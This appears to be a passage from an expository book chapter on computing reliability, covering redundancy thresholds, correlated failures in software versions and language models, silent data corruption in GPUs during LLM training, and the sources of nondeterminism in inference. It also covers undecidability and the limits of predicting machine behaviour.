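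The redundancy needed rises steeply at first and then very slowly. Increasing the bundle from 14,000 to 17,500 wires makes the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. A network the size of the human brain would need bundles of about 28,000 wires to limit serious errors to one in 10,000 years, only twice as many wires as the small computer needs. The number of wires grows with the logarithm of the number of operations. So once parts are reliable enough for copying to help, a very long calculation needs little more redundancy per part than a fairly long one.

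All of this depends on the errors being independent. Von Neumann acknowledged that a constant ε was unrealistic, since an organ's error rate could depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. He also thought it more realistic to assume that malfunctions depend on each other, but he did not attempt the calculation.

### The exact threshold

His argument showed that majority organs stop helping at ε = 1/6, but some cleverer component with three inputs might have done better. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that none can, at least for one class of circuits. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to components with any odd number k of inputs. Reliable computation is possible if and only if ε is below

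1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things from k − 1. For k = 3, C is 2, and the threshold is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. For five inputs it is about 23 percent, and for seven about 27 percent.

The proof reduces the problem to preserving a single bit. If repeated majority votes can preserve one bit indefinitely despite the components' noise, the components can be arranged to compute any function reliably. Otherwise, no arrangement of them can reliably compute functions of many inputs. "Reliably" here means only that, for every input, the output is right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed amount.

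The theorem covers formulas, which are circuits where each component feeds only one other. For circuits that reuse intermediate results, an earlier bound by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable computation with three-input components at error rates above about 21 percent. The bound leaves open whether reliable computation is possible between 17 and 21 percent.

Real electronic components have error rates far below all of these thresholds, so engineers worry much more about whether copies fail independently.

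### Copies that share a fault

A common-cause failure occurs when several copies fail together for one shared reason. Engineers can roughly allow for it by assuming that a fraction β of each copy's failures affects all the copies at once. If each copy fails with a small probability q, a trio fails with a probability of about 3q² + βq. With q = 0.001 and no common causes, three copies are about 330 times less likely to fail than one. If 5 percent of failures are shared, they are only about 19 times less likely to fail. Adding a fourth or fifth copy barely helps, because the term βq stays the same, and no number of copies can reduce the failure probability by more than a factor of 1/β.

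A design fault in identical copies is the extreme case, with β equal to 1. Three computers that run the same faulty program on the same input produce the same wrong output, and the voter passes it on because all three agree.

The Space Shuttle's four main computers ran identical software, so voting among them protected the crew from a broken computer but not from a mistake in the program. NASA therefore added a fifth computer with software from a different contractor. The first launch attempt, in April 1981, was called off because a timing error kept the fifth computer from synchronising with the other four. The error had about a 1-in-67 chance of appearing each time the crew switched the computers on.

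In the 1970s Algirdas Avižienis began to promote N-version programming, a more general version of this idea. Several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and the machine votes on the programs' answers. If the teams make different mistakes, the vote removes them.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a trusted program.

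Individually, the programs were quite good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, an excess too large for chance to plausibly explain. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Voting still cut the average chance of failure, from about 0.0007 for a single program to 0.0000367 across all 2,925 possible trios. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been about 650-fold if the programs had failed independently. A safety engineer who had assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

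Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to produce this result, even if the programmers do not copy from each other. Suppose that 99 percent of inputs cause no trouble, and that each of the rest makes one program in ten fail. A program then fails on 0.1 percent of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on one in 10,000, because they fail only on the hard inputs. In general, two programs fail together with probability p² plus the variance of the difficulty, where p is the average chance of failure, so their failures are independent only if all inputs are equally difficult.

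Avižienis and his colleagues at UCLA objected that the students had not properly followed the N-version method's rules for specifications, communication between teams and testing. In their own experiment, with six versions of an aircraft landing program in six programming languages, they found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the claim that versions fail independently, and had never said the method was useless. They also pointed to coincident failures in their critics' experiments.

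The critics were probably right that a stricter process leads to fewer shared faults. The 27 programs were short pieces of student work on one problem, so there is no reason to expect the factor of 19 to apply elsewhere. But the critics did not show that the programs fail independently, and the very high reliability figures depended on that assumption. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed that programs can in principle fail together even less often than independence would predict, if the teams use such different methods that the inputs that are hard for one team are easy for another, but it is difficult to know beforehand whether the methods differ in this way.

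### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers of AI systems now often have one language model check another, or let several vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether different models make different mistakes. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

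When both models in a pair answered wrongly on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. One pair from two different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time when both were wrong.

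Unlike Knight and Leveson's measurement, this one shows how often two wrong models agree, not how often they are wrong on the same question. Agreement still matters for voting. If two of three models are wrong and give different answers, there is no majority and the system can ask a person, but if they give the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as machines. Some answer keys also contain errors, and when good models agree on the right answer to those questions, their agreement will be counted as a shared mistake. This may partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, but it can hardly explain all of the gap between 60 and 33 percent.

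A model that judges other models can also share their mistakes, like a voter in a triple-redundant system that has the same design fault as the copies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often strong for models from the judge's own company.

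The study also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Competent screening would account for some of that, since poor applicants should rank low everywhere. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is much less likely to be judged fairly by the next than the number of firms suggests.

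### Fleets that stop together

People often rely on a fleet of identical machines as if it were a redundant system, although formally it is not. A hospital expects some of its computers to work when others break, and a city expects other cars to keep running when one stalls.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The software supplied 20 values, but a rule in the new file required a 21st, so the program read memory it should not have. Because Falcon ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many of them were at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing every time they started and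 could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A spare computer was no help if it also ran Falcon. CrowdStrike has since released such files in stages, so for a few hours the computers do not all have the same file, and a fault shows up on a small part of them first.

A different shared cause, a limited number of remote employees, made Waymo's driverless cars stop together. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out over a large area. A number of cars stopped at or near junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. According to the company, the cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it can proceed, and the blackout produced so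 many requests at once that they formed a backlog. No car was broken, and a test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because that car would have received an answer promptly.

### A million steps without an error

Voting recently worked very well in a setting quite close to von Neumann's. A language model that makes one mistake in every thousand steps has about a 1 in 10^435 chance of completing a million steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to get GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model, through a task of that length in which every step had to be right.

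The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate call to the model. Each prompt contained the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return one move and the resulting position, which then went into the next prompt.

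For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in a million steps is about 0.1 percent. The margin k needed to keep that chance fixed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as with the bundles of wires.

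The system also discarded every answer that was longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or did not follow the required format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, because a model that had become confused tended to repeat the same reasoning. Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong. These double errors had been much more common than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

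The system had to vote on every move. If each call produced many moves before a vote, two calls would rarely produce exactly the same sequence, and the longer the sequence, the more samples the system would need to pick a winner. According to the study's formula, with an error rate of 1 percent, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one multiplies the expected cost by more than 10,000.

The run finished with no errors and took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. At the list prices of the time, and assuming a few hundred tokens in and out of each call, that comes to roughly two to four thousand dollars. A program of a dozen lines solves the same puzzle in about a second for practically nothing. The researchers knew this and chose the puzzle because it let them check every step.

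Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published samples, the wrong answers came from reading one of the lists of disks from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so the system counted them as different candidates, which split the wrong votes. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. They could not say why this step was so much harder than the others. If the model had misread the list more often than not, and in the same way each time, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

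Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by the company whose laboratory led the work, suggests that such systems could eventually run in hospitals, factories and government. That would require tasks that share several properties with the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle divides obviously into tiny steps, and the researchers supplied the procedure, so the model never had to work out a plan. A short description of the current position contains everything the next step needs. Each step has one right answer, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. The researchers could also measure the model's error rate beforehand, because they knew the correct move for every position. Some clerical work and data processing may come close to having these properties. Meyerson and colleagues also had some success with multiplying five- and six-digit numbers, where the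 system had to work out the steps itself. They leave open how many important problems can be divided up in this way.

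## Why do two units of the same design behave differently?

A voter that compares the outputs of several copies of a unit relies on working copies giving the same output for the same input. Digital chips mostly do this, although no two are physically identical. When two units of the same design disagree, one may have a physical flaw. Both may also be working correctly but have added the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result.

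### Random atoms in the silicon

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes its threshold voltage. Manufacturers set this threshold partly by implanting atoms of another element, such as boron, in the silicon under the gate. They control the average number of these dopant atoms, but not how many land in a particular transistor or where they end up.

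If transistors of one design have N dopant atoms on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N from one transistor to the next, according to *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007). With 10,000 dopants, the typical deviation is 100, or 1 percent. A transistor a tenth as long and a tenth as wide has about 100 dopants, so the typical deviation is 10, or 10 percent. Threshold voltages therefore vary more as transistors shrink. They also depend on where the dopants are, because those close to the gate's insulation shift the threshold more than deeper ones. The edges of the gate are slightly ragged too, which affects short gates more than long ones. Of these sources of variation, random dopants have the worst effect, according to *Investigation of Dependence between Time-zero and Time-dependent Variability in High-k NMOS Transistors* (2016).

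Better manufacturing has only partly offset the extra variation in smaller transistors. In the standard model, the typical difference between the thresholds of two neighbouring transistors equals a coefficient divided by the square root of the gate's area. Between the 180-nanometre and 45-nanometre generations of chips, features shrank fourfold, but the coefficient fell only by about half, according to *Digital Calibration Method for High Resolution in Analog/RF Designs* (2016). Shrinking both sides of a transistor fourfold therefore roughly doubled the mismatch. In later transistors, the gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon and the channel can be left undoped. This removes a major source of mismatch, but the fins' rough edges still cause some variation.

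A chip with more transistors will contain more with extreme threshold voltages. Suppose these voltages follow a bell curve with an average of 0.4 volts and a standard deviation of 0.03. Among a billion transistors, about two will be more than six standard deviations from the average, either below 0.22 volts or above 0.58.

### How manufacturers hide the differences, and how some designers use them

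Logic circuits discard most of this variation. Each one treats any input voltage above a certain level as a one and any voltage below a lower level as a zero, then drives its output to the full high or low voltage, so small errors in voltage don't build up. This restores the signal on a single wire, as von Neumann's restoring organ did for a bundle of wires.

Differences in timing are harder to remove. A processor works in steps set by a clock, and each signal has to arrive before the next tick. Transistors with high thresholds switch more slowly, and the slowest path on the chip limits how fast the clock can run. Manufacturers therefore test finished chips at several speeds and sell the faster ones as a more expensive model, which is called speed grading or binning.

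Chip makers leave a safety margin by selling chips at speeds below those they passed in testing. A chip that passes at 3.3 gigahertz might be sold as a 3.0-gigahertz part, so heat, dips in the supply voltage and years of ageing can slow it by 9 percent before any signal arrives late. Another chip in the same box might have passed at 3.6, and the buyer could not tell the two apart by the results they compute. They may still differ in power use and temperature. Many processors raise their clock speed when they are cool enough, so two units of one model can finish the same job at different times. This rarely changes the result, except in programs where the result depends on which of several tasks changes shared data first.

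Physically unclonable functions use manufacturing variation to identify individual chips. One kind relies on ordinary memory cells. Each cell has two halves that hold each other in opposite states, and the cell settles at one or zero when the power comes on. The transistors in the two halves have slightly different thresholds, so most cells settle the same way nearly every time, whereas a perfectly symmetrical cell would settle at random. The pattern differs from chip to chip, and not even the manufacturer can choose it.

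Suppose an engineer records the start-up values of 1,000 memory cells, and about 60 of them change between two readings of the same chip. Readings of two different chips differ in about 500 cells, give or take 16. If the engineer accepts any reading that differs from the recorded one in fewer than 250 cells, the chance of accepting the wrong chip is below 1 in 10⁵⁰. A chip can also derive a secret key from the pattern, using an error-correcting code to fix the values that change. The key exists only while the chip is on, which makes it harder to steal.

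Another kind sends two signals down paths of identical design and records which arrives first. Many such paths can give one chip an enormous number of possible responses. Nobody can copy the chip, but attackers have collected enough responses from the simpler versions to train statistical models that predict the rest.

### Ageing and hidden defects

Chips also become less alike with use. Charge gradually collects in a transistor's gate insulation, which raises its threshold voltage and slows it. Current pushes metal atoms along the thinnest wires until some of them narrow or break. Both processes depend on temperature, voltage and workload, so two nearly identical chips will age differently in different machines.

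Some chips pass the factory's tests despite a weak spot, such as a narrow stretch of wire. To find them, manufacturers run chips hot and at a raised voltage for some hours. This catches only the defects that show up during that time.

A weak spot can cause occasional errors without stopping the chip. For example, it may slow one path inside a multiplier until the path has almost no safety margin. Most multiplications still come out right because they don't use the path or the signal arrives in time. But if the supply voltage dips just as a multiplication uses the path, the signal can arrive after the clock tick. The circuit then stores the old bit instead of the new one, and the multiplier returns a wrong number. Error-correcting codes protect the data in a server's memory, but arithmetic circuits usually have no such check, so the error goes unreported.

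### Wrong answers without a warning

Most software is written on the assumption that a processor either computes correctly or stops. Silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error, violates that assumption. Facebook engineers described cases from their data centres in a February 2021 preprint. A few months later, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that some processor cores occasionally miscalculated but otherwise seemed fine. They called these cores "mercurial". Both companies were finding a few of them per several thousand machines.

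The cores had passed the manufacturers' tests. The faults could lie in particular components of the processor, so a small change to a program could make it much more or much less reliable on the same machine. A programmer who sees a failure appear after an edit will naturally suspect the edit rather than the processor.

In a 2025 description of its detection methods, Meta, Facebook's parent company, put silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips engineers used to worry about, from sources such as cosmic rays. Meta does not give a time period, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it holds for AI processors, a job on 16,000 of them includes about 16 that can corrupt data, and by the product rule the chance of having none is about one in nine million.

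Meta uses three methods together to find devices that miscalculate. Fleetscanner runs targeted tests whenever a machine is out of service for maintenance, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests that last milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for program crashes that cluster on one core, without running tests, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41 percent. Meta has to repeat the tests throughout a machine's life because some devices begin to miscalculate only after months of use. No test can be exhaustive, because a fault may depend on a combination of data, voltage, clock speed and temperature.

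In *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), engineers at ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University examined 23 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. All 23 came from ByteDance's clusters and had produced silent errors. Burn-in before deployment caught only a quarter of the errors. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10 percent within six months, and 40 percent after about a year. Once a GPU began to miscalculate, it usually got worse. The vendor's analysis pointed to electrical stress that slowly changes the resistance of the computing circuits.

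The defective units did not even fail in the same way. Four of them made errors in matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, and the team tested these four in several number formats:

| Defective GPU | 32-bit, general units | 64-bit, general units | Two 16-bit formats, matrix units | Reduced 32-bit, matrix units | 8-bit integers, matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right |
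| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

All four would have passed a stress test that multiplied only 16-bit matrices. In other tests, one GPU gave wrong answers only for inputs in certain ranges. Some errors were smaller than one part in a thousand, and temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal.

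This largely explains why standard tests did so badly. Three offline tools found 20, 30 and 37.5 percent of the defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues also tried Hardware Sentinel, which found only 17.5 percent because a GPU's logs usually show nothing odd until the damage has happened. Some defective units gave a wrong result every time the engineers repeated the job that had exposed them, while others did so about once in 100 million repeats, so no test of fixed length will catch both.

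ByteDance's own tool, SDCHunter, reruns the training job itself. When training goes wrong, it splits the cluster into two halves, runs both on the same data from the last saved state, and compares short fingerprints of the intermediate results. If the fingerprints differ, it runs a third copy on spare machines to see which half is wrong. This locates the faulty group while adding less than 4 percent to the running time, and training resumes without that group within an hour. The engineers then compare the suspect machines layer by layer to find the bad GPU.

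The team reports that SDCHunter has found all 40 GPUs confirmed defective so far. That count leaves out any defective GPU that no method has caught, so the true detection rate may be lower. When the team planted artificial faults, SDCHunter found 91 percent of them. The method also depends on the copies failing differently. If every copy were corrupted in the same way, their results would match and the method would miss the fault, as it would with copies that share a design fault.

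### What the errors do to a language model

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each training step, the computer runs text through the model (the forward pass), measures the prediction error (the loss), and works backwards to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass). These proposed changes are called gradients. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a hardware error can persist long after the step in which it occurred.

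Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks for silent corruption. They ran the same training on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that kept every operation in the same order, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

On one machine, nearly 3 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on average. On others, fewer than one in a billion were wrong, and three machines made no errors in this test. Errors often came in bursts, with long correct stretches between them. The corrupted gradients differed from the true gradients by at most 5.1 percent of the true gradient's size.

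During training from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines was practically the same as on the healthy one, but their weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy run. How fast they drifted depended little on how often a machine made errors. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and after its first error its weights diverged about as fast as those of the others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the error only pushes training onto another path, and that the training process then amplifies the difference.

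A different training path does not necessarily produce a worse model. Adapting an existing model, Mistral 7B, to six question-answering tasks produced about the same accuracy on most faulty machines as on the healthy one. The answers differed no more than they did when the healthy machine processed the training examples in another order. The one severe failure was on a reading task where the healthy machine's model scored 91 percent. On one faulty machine, the loss jumped suddenly near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong. Two others had similar jumps earlier, and training recovered. Each of these models was trained entirely on a single faulty machine, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of one bad GPU among thousands.

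Some errors vanish and others do great damage, partly because of how computers store numbers. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a few significant digits and an exponent that gives the scale, as in 4.86 × 10⁻¹. In the 16-bit format common in AI, a flipped bit among the digits changes the value by at most half. A flipped exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, up to a factor of about 3 × 10³⁸.

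In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped individual bits while training small models on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent bits measurably affected the final loss, and errors in the backward pass did much more harm than errors in the forward pass. Training software usually limits damage by scaling down any gradient that is too large. But if one value becomes infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero and the software discards the whole step, which in a large cluster would include the work of every machine.

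With a fault about once every 100 steps, models trained for 10,000 steps ended up roughly where healthy ones had been after 6,000 to 7,000. The team then added a monitor that repeats a step whenever the weights change by an unusual amount. This restored the healthy result and added about 1 percent to the running time. The faults were switched off during the repeat, which favoured the monitor, because a GPU with a persistent defect may well make the same error again.

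The faults were also probably simpler than real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Fewer than 40 percent of the resulting bit-flip events involved a single bit. Only about 1 percent of corrupted results were infinite or "not a number", the values that training software notices most easily.

The forward pass is also less safe than Altenbernd and colleagues' results suggest. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the outputs of individual parts of two small models. The most lasting damage came from errors in the part that determines which earlier words the model attends to, and these errors hardly changed the loss when they occurred. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass caused larger jumps that faded. Monitoring the loss would thus catch the less harmful errors and miss the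 worse ones. Xia and colleagues instead compute the vulnerable part twice and compare the results, and they monitor the rest with less computation. For the backward pass, they multiply the gradients by a power of two. This sets more of the exponent bits to one, so a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to make it much larger. These protections add 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time.

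### Why sound hardware gives different answers

Two working machines can also get different sums from the same floating-point numbers, because rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds the exact total, 1008, to 1010.

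Real computers keep more digits, but the effect is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the additions gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

A program that adds numbers one after another always uses the same order. A GPU adds many at once, and the order can change in several ways. If a hundred cores each add a number to a shared total as soon as they are ready, the order depends on which cores finish first. Zheng and colleagues found that when a network card failed or bandwidth fluctuated, the communication software changed the route by which GPUs combined their gradients, which also changed the order of addition. Moving a job to a cluster of a different size changed the loss by more than a defective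 GPU did. Engineers who reran a suspicious job on fewer machines therefore could not tell whether they were seeing a broken chip or ordinary rounding differences.

Engineers at ByteDance once restarted the same training job ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two. It jumped again in runs five, six, eight and nine, at different steps from the earlier jumps. The cause was a hardware fault, but the engineers needed many repeats to establish this because the order of operations was not fixed.

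People often blame the same race between cores when a language model gives different answers to the same question. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time, but in practice it often varies.

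Thinking Machines Lab argues that the race between cores is not the main reason results vary. Programmers have found ways to add numbers in parallel in a fixed order, and running a typical language model involves no operations whose order depends on which core finishes first. The same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave exactly the same result a thousand times in a row.

The company instead blames batch size, the number of users' requests that a server processes together to use its hardware efficiently. If there are many requests, each core can handle whole sums alone. If there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. A hundred numbers might be added in one run or as five groups of twenty, and the last digits of the total can differ. A user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the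 server.

Whether such a server is non-deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Given the same requests, grouped in the same way, it always does the same thing. But a user controls only one of the requests and cannot see the rest, so the server can appear non-deterministic to that user.

The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can decide which one the model chooses. The model then continues from that token, so the two answers may have little in common after that.

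### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The company got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

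The company then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they split the sums the same way whatever the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least for this model and server. The figure of 80 is harder to generalise because it comes from a single prompt and must depend on how often two tokens are nearly tied and how busy the server is.

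The fix made the server slower. On one GPU with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fixed software. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62 percent longer than normal. Within two weeks, the developers of the serving program SGLang had built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent, but its tests used different hardware and longer answers, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. In tests of one 8-billion-parameter model, 50 attempts at the same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs with the normal software and one with the fix. The fix also works at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a seed, a number that determines all the random choices.

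At the time, the SGLang version did not support models that split each calculation among more than two GPUs, or "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parts for each token. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducible research. Changing the hardware can also bring the differences back. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number of GPUs, the GPU version and the batch size all affect a model's answers. The effect is largest in models that write out a long chain of reasoning first, because an early difference has more text to grow in. This is one reason an AI agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next.

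Repeatability slows training much less than it slows a public server. ByteDance uses a fixed order for all its production training, and Zheng and colleagues found that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent. This is probably because engineers choose the batch size before training and keep it fixed, while the batch size on a public server depends on how many customers are using it. The fixed order also saved ByteDance about 70 percent of its debugging time, because when healthy machines agree to the last bit, any disagreement indicates a fault.

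So an operator can get bit-identical results with almost no slowdown in training, but serving a model to users this way takes perhaps a third to two thirds more time. For many purposes that delay isn't worthwhile. A person who asks where Feynman was born doesn't need identical answers, since Queens is part of New York City and both versions are right. A team investigating an accident, however, may need to know exactly what the system did.

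Neither group can tell from repeatability whether an answer is right. If the model had given Boston as Feynman's birthplace, the fixed software would have produced Boston 1,000 times. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs got every 64-bit matrix multiplication in a test wrong. The three-digit computer that always adds 1000 + 4 first will always answer 1000, although the correct sum is 1008.

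## Why can a machine that follows fixed rules surprise its makers?

The three-digit computer that always answers 1000 is deterministic, meaning that its behavior is fixed by rules, but this is only one sense in which a machine can be predictable. A person can know every rule of a machine without knowing what it will do next Tuesday, because they still have to work out what follows from the rules. Sometimes that takes too long, sometimes no general method exists, and sometimes the answer depends on differences in the starting state that are too small to measure.

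### Too many states to check

A memory of 300 bits, or just under 38 bytes, can hold a phrase like "turn left at the next set of lights". It has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so there are about 20 billion states for each atom.

Faster computers hardly help to check every case. In his 1988 paper *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined an ideal computer that checks one case in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it ran for 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, it could check every combination of at most 137 yes-or-no facts. Checking every state of the 300-bit memory would take it about 2 × 10⁵⁹ years.

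The number of states is only an upper limit on the work, though. A 300-bit counter that adds one at each tick would eventually pass through all 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, but anyone can say what it will show after a million ticks. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, yet in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer needed only about 10¹⁴ calculations to prove that neither player can force a win. The proof could skip most positions because showing that a player can at least draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

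How hard a system is to predict also depends on what one wants to predict. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem illustrated this with a joke in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which Lem.pl's *Chaos and order* reprints. Mr Smith, a bank clerk, lives with his aunt and a female lodger in a house with a glass front. Whenever the aunt goes down to the cellar for vegetables, Smith kisses the lodger. An observer who tried to predict the kisses from the molecules in the three bodies would have some 3 × 10²⁵ paths to calculate, and the Sun would probably go out first. An observer who treats the house as a system of three bodies can predict the kisses easily, but cannot say whether Smith will hold the lodger's chin. Lem admitted that real people are less regular. But many machines are regular enough that a passenger can predict that a lift will stop level with a floor without knowing anything about its circuits.

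### Questions that no program can always answer

Any program that fits on a disk is tiny compared with the number of states it can produce, so its behaviour must have some regularity. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can find all such regularities, or even solve the halting problem, the simple question of whether a program will ever stop.

Suppose a program H could correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether that program stops on that input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

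In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns a program's results rather than its text, then no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever issue the command "fire". Given any program and input, one could write a new program that runs the old one on that input, discards its output, and then issues "fire". The new program issues "fire" exactly when the old one stops, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

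These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still analyse particular ones. A program without loops, for example, always stops. The theorems also allow a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A checker that approves programs without loops and returns "don't know" for the rest will never be wrong. Engineers who need guarantees write their programs in a restricted style so that such tools, which include formal proof, rarely fail to reach a result. The theorems also don't cover questions with a time limit. One can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

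Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with 300 bits of memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state within about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats itself forever. In principle, one can therefore always find out whether it stops, but in practice there are again too many states to check.

Short programs can be hard to analyse too. One program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it stops after 10 steps. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. Anyone can run the program on a given number, but mathematicians spent decades trying without success to prove that it stops for every positive whole number.

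### Small differences that grow

Some rules magnify any error in the starting value. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). If x is exactly 0.75, the result is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the number never changes. A second machine with the same rule starts one ten-billionth higher:

| Step | First machine | Second machine |
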